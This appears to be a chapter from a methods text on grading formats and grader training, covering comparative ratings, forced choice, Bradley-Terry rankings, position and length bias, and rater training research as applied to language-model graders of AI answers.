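A lenient grader can give ten answers a 5 each but can't rank all ten first. Comparative formats rely on this constraint. The grader says which answer is better and doesn't have to decide what a 5 means.

In a ranking, the grader puts all the workers or answers in order. In a paired comparison, the grader sees two at a time and picks the better one, so comparing every pair takes 45 judgements for ten workers and 4,950 for a hundred. A forced distribution fixes the share that gets each grade, such as a fifth of the staff for each grade from 1 to 5. On a relative percentile scale, which the psychologist Richard Goffin and colleagues have studied, the grader places each worker between 0 and 100, where 50 is the average for the group. This reference point makes leniency harder, but a grader can still place everyone above 50. In forced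 choice, which the US Army developed in the 1940s, the grader compares statements about one worker instead of comparing workers.

### What a comparison cancels

The model of halo from earlier sections needs one more term. Let $a$ be the grader's leniency, the same for every answer. The score of answer $i$ on criterion $c$ is then

$$y_{ic} = x_{ic} + a + h_i + u_{ic}$$

where $x_{ic}$ is the true score, $h_i$ the grader's impression of the answer and $u_{ic}$ random error. A grader who compares answers $i$ and $j$ goes by the difference:

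$$y_{ic}-y_{jc} = (x_{ic}-x_{jc}) + (h_i-h_j) + (u_{ic}-u_{jc})$$

The leniency has cancelled out, but the difference between the two impressions remains, and it favours the same answer on every criterion.

Suppose that of three answers, A is the most accurate and least clear, C is the clearest and least accurate, and B is in the middle on both. A grader who likes A ranks them A, B, C for both accuracy and clarity. The average rank is 2 on both criteria and the grader has used every rank, so the scores show no leniency or range restriction. But the two rankings correlate at 1, while the true ones correlate at −1.

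This may be why the model graders in Multi-Crit, which also compared responses, missed so many trade-offs even in separate calls.

### Forced choice

The designers of a forced-choice form collect descriptions of workers and measure how flattering each one sounds and how well it separates good workers from poor ones. They then group statements that sound equally flattering but differ in how well they separate workers. On a form for the insulin question, "is warm and polite" and "says when to call for help" might sound equally good, but only choosing the second would earn a point, so a grader who wants to give a high score doesn't know which to choose.

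Lovell and Haner used forced choice to collect students' opinions of college instructors. Each of their 20 blocks had two favourable and two unfavourable statements, and the student chose the most and the least characteristic of the four. Highland and Berkshire (1951), in *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating*, compared six forms for rating Air Force instructors and found blocks that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements in this way inferior. Blocks of four favourable statements generally worked better.

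The Army had a strong reason to try something new because, according to Highland and Berkshire, raters using its previous form had placed more than 98% of officers in the "excellent" categories. They also describe an Army comparison of five reporting methods in which forced choice had consistently higher validity than the four more conventional ones. However, they point out that such validity figures are correlations with other ratings or rankings, not with measured job performance. A general impression of an officer that affected both sets of judgements would raise the correlation.

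Army officers disliked the forced-choice form because they couldn't tell how highly they had rated someone. According to an account quoted in *Halo in a Multidimensional Forced-Choice Performance Evaluation Scale* (King, 1978), the Army abandoned the form in 1950 because raters had "concentrated on finding ways to beat the system". A hidden scoring key also makes it hard to tell a worker what to improve.

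King tried to make the format more informative by building a form for a state police force with four criteria: leadership, judgement, report-writing and interpersonal relations. He collected ratings of between 740 and 1,060 officers on each of three occasions. Halo, measured as a grader's tendency to rate an officer higher or lower than other graders did on every criterion, made up 22% of the variance in scores, compared with an average of 28% in earlier published studies. Differences between criteria made up 14%, compared with 8.8%, but more than half of that disappeared when King left out interpersonal relations. The earlier studies covered other jobs and other graders, so the form may not explain all of the improvement. Its scores also correlated at .77 with those from an ordinary graphic scale, which takes much less work to build.

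Forced choice can counter halo more directly if each block contains statements about different criteria. A supervisor who admires a manager can't then raise every criterion at once, because choosing "plans well" means not choosing "listens well". In *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice* (2016), Brown, Inceoglu and Lin compared this format with ordinary scales in assessments of 922 managers on 16 competencies. The ordinary scales produced high correlations even between competencies that should be unrelated. They recommend forced choice for preventing such biases and suggest it works because comparing behaviours makes people distinguish between them more finely.

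The drawback is that choosing between two criteria doesn't show how well a manager does on either, since someone can plan better than they listen and do both badly. If the form is scored by counting choices, every manager gets the same total, and scores on the criteria will tend to correlate negatively whatever the managers are like. The same thing happened when researchers subtracted the overall rating to remove halo. Brown and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each choice as a comparison between two underlying qualities, which can avoid this problem.

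### Are comparative ratings more accurate?

Several studies of people suggest that comparative ratings have advantages over ordinary ones. In Goffin and colleagues' study of 170 managers at an assessment centre, relative percentile ratings helped predict the centre's evaluations even after the researchers had accounted for ordinary ratings. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) cites four earlier studies as showing that comparative ratings are more spread out and more accurate.

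Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues (2024), in *Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS*, had 152 people rate videotaped performances using a relative percentile scale and a behaviourally anchored scale. The percentile scale reduced leniency more, but participants thought the anchored scale was fairer and more accurate. An employer that used the percentile scale could therefore get less lenient scores, but its supervisors might trust the scale less.

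Format may also matter less than the number of graders. Bayroff, Haggerty and Rundquist (1954), in *Validity of Ratings as Related to Rating Techniques and Conditions*, tested graphic scales and a version of forced choice with about 400 Army officers. They found that averaging several people's ratings was a more effective way to raise validity than changing the format.

#### Best in a weak group

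Comparative ratings lose meaning outside the group in which they were made. Highland and Berkshire warned that people with the same rank in different groups can differ widely in ability. Under a forced distribution, these differences lead to wrong decisions about pay or dismissal.

Suppose a company assigns workers to teams of five at random and requires every supervisor to give one 5, one 4, one 3, one 2 and one 1. About 33% of teams ($.8^5$) will have nobody from the company's weakest fifth, but someone on each of those teams must still get a 1. Even if every supervisor ranks the team perfectly, only about half of all workers will get the grade that matches their fifth of the company.

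Larger groups reduce the problem if their members are a random sample, but not if a department has hired unusually good people. A forced distribution over five AI drafts of the insulin answer would give one of them a 5 even if all five contained a dangerous dose.

### A language model grades chief executives

Rilke and Sliwka collected published rating distributions from firms with five-point scales and found that managers very rarely gave the bottom two grades and gave most employees the middle grade or the one above it. They then gave the same kind of rating task to a language model, GPT-5-mini.

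The model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The prompt gave only the person's name, the company and the scale, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. It gave about 60% of the executives the middle grade and almost none the lowest.

A second prompt described a forced distribution, in which the model should give a 1 to anyone in the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to anyone in the next fifth, and so on. About 100 people should have received a 1. The model gave a 1 to one person (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five chief executives per request, the share with a 1 rose only to 0.8%.

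Some of this caution is reasonable. Cronbach's algebra shows that a grader with little information makes smaller errors by staying near the average. But this instruction requires an average of 3, and the model's average was about 3.57. Rating in groups of five spread the scores out more and raised the average to about 3.68. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human writing about business leaders, which is mostly positive, but they did not test this.

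The instruction worked much better on job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications at five quality levels, and a separate instance rated them without access to the intended level. With groups of five and the forced-distribution prompt, the rater gave each grade to roughly 20% of the applications.

A grader could hit the target exactly by giving one of each grade to every group at random, so hitting it doesn't prove that the grades were right. But the average gap between the grade and the intended level also fell, from about .68 points when the model rated applications singly to .53 when it rated them in groups of five. A perfect ranker that had to give one of each grade to every randomly formed group would be off by about .59 points. The model did slightly better, so it was probably not just ranking each group and handing out one of each grade. Groups of three brought almost no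 improvement with this prompt. The same model also wrote and rated the applications, which made the test easier.

Score statistics can also supply a standard, in place of a comparison group. In a third test, the model rated people who had typed out text from hard-to-read images, and the prompt gave the average and standard deviation of all workers' scores. The model placed workers in fifths fairly well even when it rated them one at a time. A developer could similarly tell a grader how earlier answers to the same question had scored.

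### How wins become a ranking

AI developers often compare two systems' answers to the same prompt and record which one wins. To turn the results into a ranking, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\pi$. The probability that system A beats system B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

Suppose A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B beats C in 20 of 30, and A beats C in 24 of 30. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because they predict that A beats B 4/6 of the time, B beats C 2/3 and A beats C 4/5. With real results, software finds the strengths that fit best. Many leaderboards convert the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, where doubling a system's strength adds about 120 points.

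The model also accounts for the difficulty of a system's opponents. Suppose D has faced only C and won 24 of 30, while E has faced only A and won 15 of 30. D's win rate is 80% and E's is 50%, but both have a strength of 4 because E matched A, the best of the original three. The many-facet Rasch model adjusts for harsh graders similarly. Both models need results that connect everyone through shared opponents or shared work.

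The strengths, like ranks, are only relative. Doubling all of them changes none of the predictions, so the model can't show whether A is good enough to use. A developer can address this by adding to the comparisons an answer that experts consider barely acceptable. Answers that regularly beat it should be good enough, provided the grader judges as the experts do.

Giving each system a single number can also hide disagreements, as Feuer and colleagues argue of the Arena-Hard ratings. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 20 of 30 comparisons, every system wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same strength. The model then wrongly predicts an even split in every pairing. Such a cycle could arise if A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, C is more complete than A, and the grader pays attention to a different quality in each pair.

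### How finely each format separates AI systems

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how large a difference between two systems has to be before a benchmark can detect it. The main experiment used 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine model graders scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5 on one general rubric, three times each. The questions came from three well-known benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand chose for its ability to separate systems.

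The dependability formula from the section on severity applies here, with AI systems in place of people. One source of error is that a particular grader may favour a particular system. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance among systems and $\sigma_{sg}^2$ the variance from such preferences, then with one grader and an unlimited number of questions, dependability can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sg}^2}$$

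More questions give a more precise estimate of what this one grader thinks of each system. They don't show whether other graders would agree.

The table gives the noise floor for the number of questions shown. This is the smallest difference between two systems' average scores that the benchmark can distinguish from zero with one grader and one run. The last two columns give the ceiling on dependability for all nine graders and for the six current ones, which exclude an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate.

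| Question set | Questions | Noise floor (0–5 scale) | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 0.41 | .706 | .829 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.54 | .600 | .798 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.61 | .792 | .918 |
| Anand's selected set | 30 | 1.24 | .746 | .929 |

The selected set has the highest floor partly because its systems' averages spanned 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench.

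Anand also collected 60 improvements that published papers reported on scales of this kind. The median was 0.28 points, below every floor in the table, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor. Some of the improvements below the floor may still be real, but the measurement can't confirm them. The floors come from all nine graders, so they would probably be lower with current ones.

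In the comparison test, four graders chose between each of 12 systems and a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, judging each pair twice in each order. The ceiling rose to .986, and Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from scoring answers one at a time, not from using model graders.

The result favours comparison, but less strongly than Anand's comparison with separate scoring suggests. Anand uses separate-scoring ceilings of .600 to .798, but three of the four for current graders are above .80. After Anand left out the 2023 models, the comparison ceiling was .954 to .974, with a lower bound of .824. Separate scoring with current graders exceeded that lower bound on three of the four question sets.

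Part of the gain from comparisons may also come from ignoring how widely each grader spreads its scores. Suppose one grader gives three systems 1, 3 and 5, and another gives them 3, 3.5 and 4. They agree on the order, but the analysis counts the different gaps as disagreement. If they compared the systems in pairs instead, both would pick the same winners. Standardising each grader's scores would remove some of this disagreement without any comparisons.

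Small differences were also hard to detect with paired comparisons. With one grader and 805 questions, the noise floor was 9.8 percentage points of win rate, while the median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points. The reported variances suggest that the floor was high mainly because there was only one grader, although Anand attributes it to having only a few hundred questions. Graders' preferences for particular systems had a variance of .0011, so with one grader the floor would be $1.96\sqrt{2\times .0011}$, or about 9.2 points, even with unlimited questions. Adding a second grader lowers the floor to 7.1 points with the same 805 questions.

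Another option is to improve separate scoring. When Anand replaced the general rubric on MT-Bench with the benchmark's own prompt, a 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from .623 to .798 on matched material, and the cost per request stayed the same.

### Preferring the first answer or the longer one

The order in which a grader sees two answers can affect which one it prefers. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. That is more than the median published improvement of 7.0 points. The advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting 8.6 points from every result would not correct for order.

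Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest grader, changed its verdict on 32% of them, and four MiniMax models changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across eight graders, the more accurate ones changed far fewer verdicts (a correlation of −.96). A grader's verdict may change because it favors one position or because the two answers are nearly equal.

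Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives each system the favoured position equally often. This doubles the number of requests but cancels the position's advantage, even when the size of that advantage differs between systems. In Anand's audit of papers that use model graders to compare AI systems, only 15.9% controlled the order. Some of the others may have scored answers separately and so had no order to control.

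Reversing the order can't correct a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer stays longer in either position. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a fair test adds words without adding content. Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding. Their measure of bias toward length was .547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about .13 for the MiniMax models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text by making responses wordier without changing their meaning, and found the graders even more vulnerable to length than to order.

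*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference also differs between model families, so a correction developed for one company's grader may not work for another's. Style also had a large effect. The measured bias ranged from .10 to .76 before any correction and could put systems that use less formatting at a disadvantage.

Length is a problem for separate scoring as well as for comparisons. When Anand's graders scored answers separately, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores on the three public benchmarks (correlations of .21 to .25). The correlation was −.004 on the selected questions, which set explicit limits on format and length. A developer can therefore reduce this bias in both comparisons and separate scoring by stating the required length in the task.

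## Training graders

Changing the rating form did little for accuracy, so psychologists also tried training the graders. Rater error training, the older method, teaches graders to recognise and avoid halo, leniency and similar patterns. Frame-of-reference training teaches them what good and poor work look like on each criterion, then has them practise scoring and compare their scores with experts'. A developer can train a model grader in similar ways by warning it about these patterns in its prompt, showing it scored examples, or tuning it on expert scores.

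### Learning to avoid errors

Latham, Wexley and Pursell, in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975), randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, the managers watched videotapes of another manager making a particular error while judging a job candidate. They rated the candidate, guessed the other manager's rating and discussed the difference.

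Six months later, Latham and colleagues tested everyone with new tapes. The two halves of each group saw versions that differed only in something irrelevant. For example, everyone rated the same average applicant, but half had just seen a strong applicant and half a weak one. On a nine-point scale, the untrained managers gave the average applicant 3.0 after the strong one and 6.5 after the weak one, while the workshop group gave 5.8 and 5.9.

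In the test for halo, the managers first read a folder of either very favorable or very unfavorable information about an applicant, with nothing about education. They then watched the applicant answer questions about education, and rated education along with other job-related factors. Untrained managers rated the applicant's education 6.8 after the unfavorable folder and 8.4 after the favorable one, while the workshop group rated it 8.1 and 8.5.

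This is better evidence than a drop in correlations, but only ten people in each group saw each version, so a moderate error could have gone undetected. On the test of whether managers favour people like themselves, the workshop group's two averages still differed by a point (3.7 and 4.7), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study also had no true scores, so 5.8 and 5.9 could both have been wrong.

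Telling people about an error was not enough to correct it in two experiments. Latham and colleagues describe a 1952 experiment in which a detailed lecture did not change how supervisors rated, but a group discussion did. In a 1973 experiment, people who were warned against comparing each applicant with the previous one still did so, and only an intensive workshop made a clear difference.

Later programmes often taught the statistical patterns directly. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist John Bernardin gave students up to an hour of training, with definitions and graphs of lenient and halo-prone scores. Students who had more training showed less leniency and halo when they rated their own instructors.

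Bernardin and Pence then tested whether such scores were more accurate. In their 1980 experiment, they split 72 students into three groups: one learned to avoid halo and leniency, one discussed the criteria and examples of good, middling and poor performance, and one had no training. All the students rated two instructors on 13 criteria, using a seven-point scale, and Bernardin and Pence compared their ratings with those of a separate group. The students trained to avoid halo and leniency showed less of both, but their ratings were significantly less accurate than those of either the discussion group or the untrained group.

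*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports Bernardin and Pence's explanation that the students had learned a new response pattern, in which they gave lower scores and varied them more between criteria, whatever the instructor had done. If an instructor deserves a 5 on every criterion, a student who believes that equal scores are a mistake may give 6, 4 and 5, which looks more discriminating but is less accurate.

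Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, separated the effects more cleanly. She randomly assigned 108 students to four equal groups. One group received error training, one received "accuracy training" (an early form of frame-of-reference training), one received a mixture of the two, and one received no training. Each programme lasted 90 minutes and included practice on the same two tapes. The students then scored six of Borman's videotaped managers on five criteria.

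| Training | Average distance from true scores | Correlation with true scores | Excess correlation among criteria | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | .68 | .50 | +.27 |
| Error | 1.22 | .77 | .05 | +.38 |
| Accuracy | .92 | .84 | .40 | −.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | .77 | .11 | −.03 |

The fourth column shows how far the correlations among a student's scores exceeded the true correlations, on a transformed scale. Error training removed almost all of this excess, but it didn't bring the scores significantly closer to the true scores or change leniency. The accuracy-trained students kept most of the excess correlation and still gave the most accurate scores.

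Several students in the mixed group told Pulakos that they had spread out their scores to avoid the errors, although they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. This is the response pattern Bernardin and Pence meant. The mixed group also had twice as much to learn in the same 90 minutes, which may explain part of its poorer result.

In Pulakos's study, error training somewhat improved the correlation between the students' ratings and the true scores, a more favorable result than Bernardin and Pence's. Borman found no clear effect on accuracy in two earlier studies. Error training can evidently reduce measured halo, but its effect on accuracy has ranged from harmful to mildly helpful.

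### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and another psychologist, Buckley, proposed replacing error training with frame-of-reference training. The 45-minute session that Hoffman and colleagues compared with their new rating form is a typical example:

1. The trainer explains that graders will score each criterion separately, then reads out the definitions and scale descriptions while they follow on the form.
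2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn different scores on each criterion.
3. The graders watch and score a practice video of someone who does well on some criteria and badly on others.
4. The group compares its scores on a whiteboard and discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each criterion and explains the reasons for it.

The uneven performance in the practice video matters because a grader who relies on a general impression will get some criteria wrong, and the trainer's feedback will show which ones.

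Across four experiments, 302 students had this training. Another 169 had a session of the same length with the definitions and a general film about appraisal, but no practice. Everyone then rated two videotaped executives, one good and one poor. The difference between the executives accounted for 54.6% of the variance in the trained students' scores and 33.5% in the others'. Both groups rated the good executive about the same, but the untrained students rated the poor one higher on five of the six scores, which were five criteria and an overall rating.

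The training did not make graders' scores on different criteria more distinct. Those scores correlated at .42 on average in the trained group and .39 in the control group. But there was little difference for graders to detect, because the poor executive's target scores were 2.7 on four criteria and 3.5 on the fifth. These tapes therefore couldn't show whether training helps graders judge someone with very uneven strengths.

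*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis of 29 studies, compared four kinds of training. It found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of .83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a later meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies, found a smaller average improvement of .50 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained grader is more accurate than about 80% of untrained graders on the first estimate and about 69% on the second.

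Roch and colleagues found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. The largest gains were in Borman's measure, which is the correlation between a grader's scores and the true scores, and in how accurately graders report what someone did. A large gain on Borman's measure means that graders got better at telling who was stronger on a criterion, but their scores could still be too high or too low to use with a pass mark.

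In Stamoulis's experiment, training improved three of Cronbach's four components of rating accuracy, all except the overall level of the ratings. Training can also improve the level. In Pulakos's study, accuracy training removed nearly all of the leniency. Graders who need correct pass rates should check the level separately.

Most of this evidence comes from students who watched a few tapes and rated them immediately. Of the six early studies that Stamoulis reviews, five used undergraduates. The sixth gave university supervisors two days of training and found only a limited gain in accuracy.

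Bernardin and Buckley intended the training mainly for graders with unusual standards, because they assumed everyone else already knew what the organisation wanted. Stamoulis tested this and found no sign that the training improved these graders' accuracy more than other graders'. Employers therefore have little evidence for training only the graders who disagree with their colleagues.

### Explanation or practice?

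Frame-of-reference training combines an explanation of the standard with practice and feedback, and many studies can't show which part helps. Stamoulis points out that in three early experiments only the frame-of-reference group practised, and in two of them that group also had more time.

*Rater training*, a later experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, compared each part of the training separately against a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The explanatory content made graders agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

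This result is consistent with what happened to Bernardin and Pence's second group, who discussed the criteria and examples of each level without practising. Stamoulis reports that these students were no more accurate than untrained students. Pulakos's results suggest that the kind of feedback also matters. Both of her main groups practised on the same tapes, but one received feedback on its errors and the other on the accuracy of its scores. The second group's scores ended up much closer to the true scores.

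However, the printed examples on Hoffman and colleagues' form helped about as much as the whole training session, without any practice. Examples can evidently help people who would otherwise have only a definition. The control group in the later experiment may also have already known the criteria well enough not to need further explanation.

Clear criteria seem to make training easier. In Pulakos's study, accuracy training helped on only three of the five criteria, including developing the subordinate, where the top score called for concrete actions such as setting dates for follow-up meetings. The training didn't help on establishing rapport, where the top score called for discussing problems in a "warm and supportive manner". If graders can't tell what counts as warm, a trainer's feedback on one tape gives them little to apply to the next.

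### Training people to grade AI outputs

People who rate AI answers for a company usually score written text, so studies of essay graders are a closer guide than studies using videotaped managers, though the evidence is still indirect. Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Weigle in which 16 graders scored essays before and after training. They became more consistent, but some remained harsher than others. So a company would still need to estimate each person's severity after training, for example with the many-facet Rasch model.

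Graders may not need to train in groups. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced graders to train either in a group with discussion or at their own pace with individual trainer meetings. The graders then scored 50 essays for which experts had agreed on scores. The two methods were equally effective, but group training took more time and money. Over 99% of the scores were within one point of the experts', so there was limited room for either method to do better. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

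Companies that hire people to label data often mix in gold-standard items, whose correct scores are already known. A company can use these items to train graders as well as to remove inaccurate ones. If it tells graders which scores were wrong and why, they get the practice and feedback that improved accuracy in appraisal research. The company then needs new items to check whether accuracy has improved, since graders may remember the ones they have discussed.

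A calibration session can also improve the rubric. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes a session on comments that surgeons give to trainees. A language model had already scored the comments, and two people with surgical knowledge scored 30 of them without seeing the model's scores. The sample included high, middling and low scores on each of six criteria. The two discussed any disagreement of two or more points and settled on a score. When both had independently given the same score but the model's score was different, the comment became a new example in the rubric.

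This adds examples of the cases the model gets wrong to the rubric. It doesn't show that the new rubric is more accurate, which would require testing it on another set of comments with trusted scores. The work was also done by people. Two people who agree may be making the same mistake.

Developers can give model graders a similar entrance test. *SGHA* (2026), a system that proposes research problems, uses five models from different companies to grade its outputs. Before scoring the proposals, each model receives calibration examples that range from vague ideas to well-defined problems with sources. The developers check that it rates the well-defined problems above the vague ideas. They don't adjust its prompt in response, so this step tests the graders without training them.

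### Warnings in a model grader's prompt

*LLM Judges as Raters* concludes that model graders make much the same kinds of errors as untrained people, so training them is a natural thing to try. The easiest method is a warning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling a model grader to ignore the order of the responses and to penalise unnecessary length.

A warning like this reduces some biases more than others. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three model graders on seven biases, with 500 pairs of answers for each. For three of the biases, they had another model rewrite the answers so that the wrong one had the feature that the bias favors. In the authority test, for example, the wrong answer cited invented studies and the right one cited nothing. Each prompt either had no warning or described the bias being tested.

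The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with a warning for these three biases.

| Grader | Invented authority | Confident tone | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 → 90.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 97.6 → 96.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.2 → 82.8 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 → 74.8 | 92.8 → 96.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |

The warning improved accuracy by a large amount against invented authority, but by an average of only about 1.3 points on the other five biases that Yin and colleagues measured by accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly in six of the 18 comparisons, including all three for formatting.

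Unlike Bernardin and Pence's students, these graders usually became more accurate after a warning. But their test made it much easier for a warning to help. The wrong answer was always the one with invented citations, so a grader could have scored 100% by choosing the answer without citations. Some of the instructors the students rated might have deserved similar scores across the criteria, so avoiding similar scores could make the students' ratings less accurate.

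If one comparison in five contains a trap like the invented citations, the warning adds 11.8 points to Claude's accuracy on those comparisons and 2.4 points overall. The overall gain would disappear if the warning also made Claude reject a good answer for its genuine citations in 3% of the other comparisons. Yin and colleagues checked that their rewrites kept the original facts, but they didn't test pairs in which the answer with citations was better.

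They also tried a second method, in which the grader reviews its first verdict for bias and then gives a second verdict. This improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. It was less effective than a warning against invented authority. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong, and the review corrected 28, compared with 62 for the warning. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake but judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question.

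The review resembles the discussion in Latham and colleagues' workshop, except that nobody tells the grader whether its verdict was right. It could therefore help the grader catch errors that it can recognise once it looks for them, but it might do little if the grader has misunderstood the standard.

Warning a grader against leniency may lower the average score it gives without improving its judgement of which omissions matter. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal questions, began with a checklist that gave too many answers the top score. A stricter regrade corrected this but penalised ordinary omissions too heavily. The developers then wrote a third rubric that kept a high standard for the top score but dropped some of the automatic limits.

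Xiong and colleagues' instruction to keep criteria separate is closer to a warning against halo, and it wasn't enough to prevent halo in GPT-4o's scores. A fuller counterpart to Bernardin and Pence's experiment would have a model grader score ordinary answers with and without a warning, then compare its scores with experts' scores. Some of the answers would be equally good on every criterion. If the warning lowered the correlations among criteria but moved the grader's scores further from the experts', it would have had the same effect on the model as the training had on the students.

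### Scored examples

A scored example in a prompt resembles the second step of frame-of-reference training, in which the trainer describes work at different levels. The resemblance is closer when the example includes expert scores and the reasons for them, but many prompts contain less than that.

Lail and Markham (2026) tested whether giving a model grader a single example improved its accuracy on 1,753 questions, each with one good response and three worse ones (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*). The grader scored every response from 1 to 10 and counted as correct only if it gave the good response the highest score. GPT-5.4 was correct 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad example. An example from a different category, such as a mathematics answer for a safety question, helped as much as a good example from the same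 category.

If an off-topic example works as well as a relevant one, the grader probably isn't learning the standard for that kind of question. Lail and Markham suggest that the example anchors the scale. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores for each response: accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy by 3.0 points with a single score and by 2.1 points with the average of eight.

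The example had no explanation, and its score came from GPT-5.4 itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about examples that experts have scored and explained. It also would not show any improvement in severity, because severity doesn't affect which response scores highest.

Showing a model more scored examples doesn't necessarily correct a bias in its ratings. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score clock faces drawn by older adults, a common test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 for an unrecognisable drawing to 5 for an accurate clock. The models avoided both ends of the scale, often giving a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. GPT-5 still did this after seeing 30 scored drawings, five at each level.

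Some of the pattern is unavoidable, since any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 has to be upward. But image models that Zhang and colleagues tuned on human-scored drawings used the ends of the scale about as often as people did. The best one was off by .52 points on average, compared with .67 for GPT-5 when it was given no examples. This result only indirectly supports tuning a model to grade AI outputs, because the tuned models weren't language models and the drawings were made by people.

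Examples can also give graders too little guidance on what deserves a low score. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), six models graded students' answers in a bioinformatics course. With graded examples but no rubric, they scored more generously than the teaching assistants. Examples alone worked reasonably well for simpler questions, where most new answers would resemble one of them. In practice, the course used both examples and a rubric.

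Some evidence suggests that human-scored examples can teach graders more than how to use a scale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared putting human-rated examples in tuned graders' prompts with leaving the prompts alone and using human ratings to apply a linear correction to the scores for each rubric. On new items, the examples produced better correlations with human scores than the correction did. For one of the two graders, the corrected scores always correlated less well with human scores than the uncorrected ones did. The examples must have changed how the graders distinguished between items, since changing the scale didn't have the same effect.

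Any number in the prompt may also influence the grader directly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested prompts that mentioned a score from an earlier round of revision. The scores were random numbers below the pass mark, so they contained no information about the output. The study concludes that such scores compromise a grader's independence. A score for a different answer, such as an example, may have less influence, but a developer can check by changing the example's score and seeing whether the scores for new answers move in the same direction.

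### Copying the scores without the standard

A person who has practised with feedback applies what they learned to the next piece of work, but a model grader can do this only if the developer repeats the examples in the prompt or tunes the model. Examples in a prompt therefore correspond mainly to the explanation in frame-of-reference training. In one experiment, that explanation improved agreement but not accuracy. Tuning on expert scores is closer to practice with feedback, because each error changes the model.

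Tuning can only teach a grader the standard reflected in the scores used to train it. For example, the self-distillation remedy for rubric interference trained models to match their own separate verdicts, which weren't always right.

Even when trained on expert scores, a grader can learn how often each score occurs without learning what makes an answer deserve it. Suppose experts give 10% of answers a 2, 30% a 3, 50% a 4 and 10% a 5. Before tuning, the grader ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a point too low, so its average error is 1 point and it never matches the experts exactly. After tuning, it gives every answer a 4. It now matches the experts half the time, and its average error is 0.6 points. Both measures have improved, but its scores no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones.

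Correlation with expert scores exposes this extreme case, because scores that never vary can't correlate with anything. A less obvious case is a grader that has learned that answers about medication usually get a 4 and answers about diet usually get a 3. Its scores will correlate with the experts' across the whole collection, but it may still be unable to tell a good answer about insulin from a dangerous one. Comparing answers to the same question keeps the grader from getting credit for recognizing the topic.

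A developer can also test the grader on a new sample with a different mix of quality. If 60% of the new answers deserve a 2 and the grader still gives mostly 4s, it has copied the old distribution of scores. When the prompt includes scored examples, the developer can also shuffle their scores. If the grader does just as well with a 5 attached to the worst example, it wasn't using the examples to learn the standard.

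The choice of examples also affects halo. If every example is good on all criteria or bad on all of them, a grader can reproduce the scores from one general impression. The practice video in frame-of-reference training avoids this by showing someone with both strengths and weaknesses. Similar examples for the insulin question would include a clear, reassuring answer with a wrong dose and an accurate answer that the patient couldn't understand, each with expert scores and the reasons for them.

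## Averaging several graders

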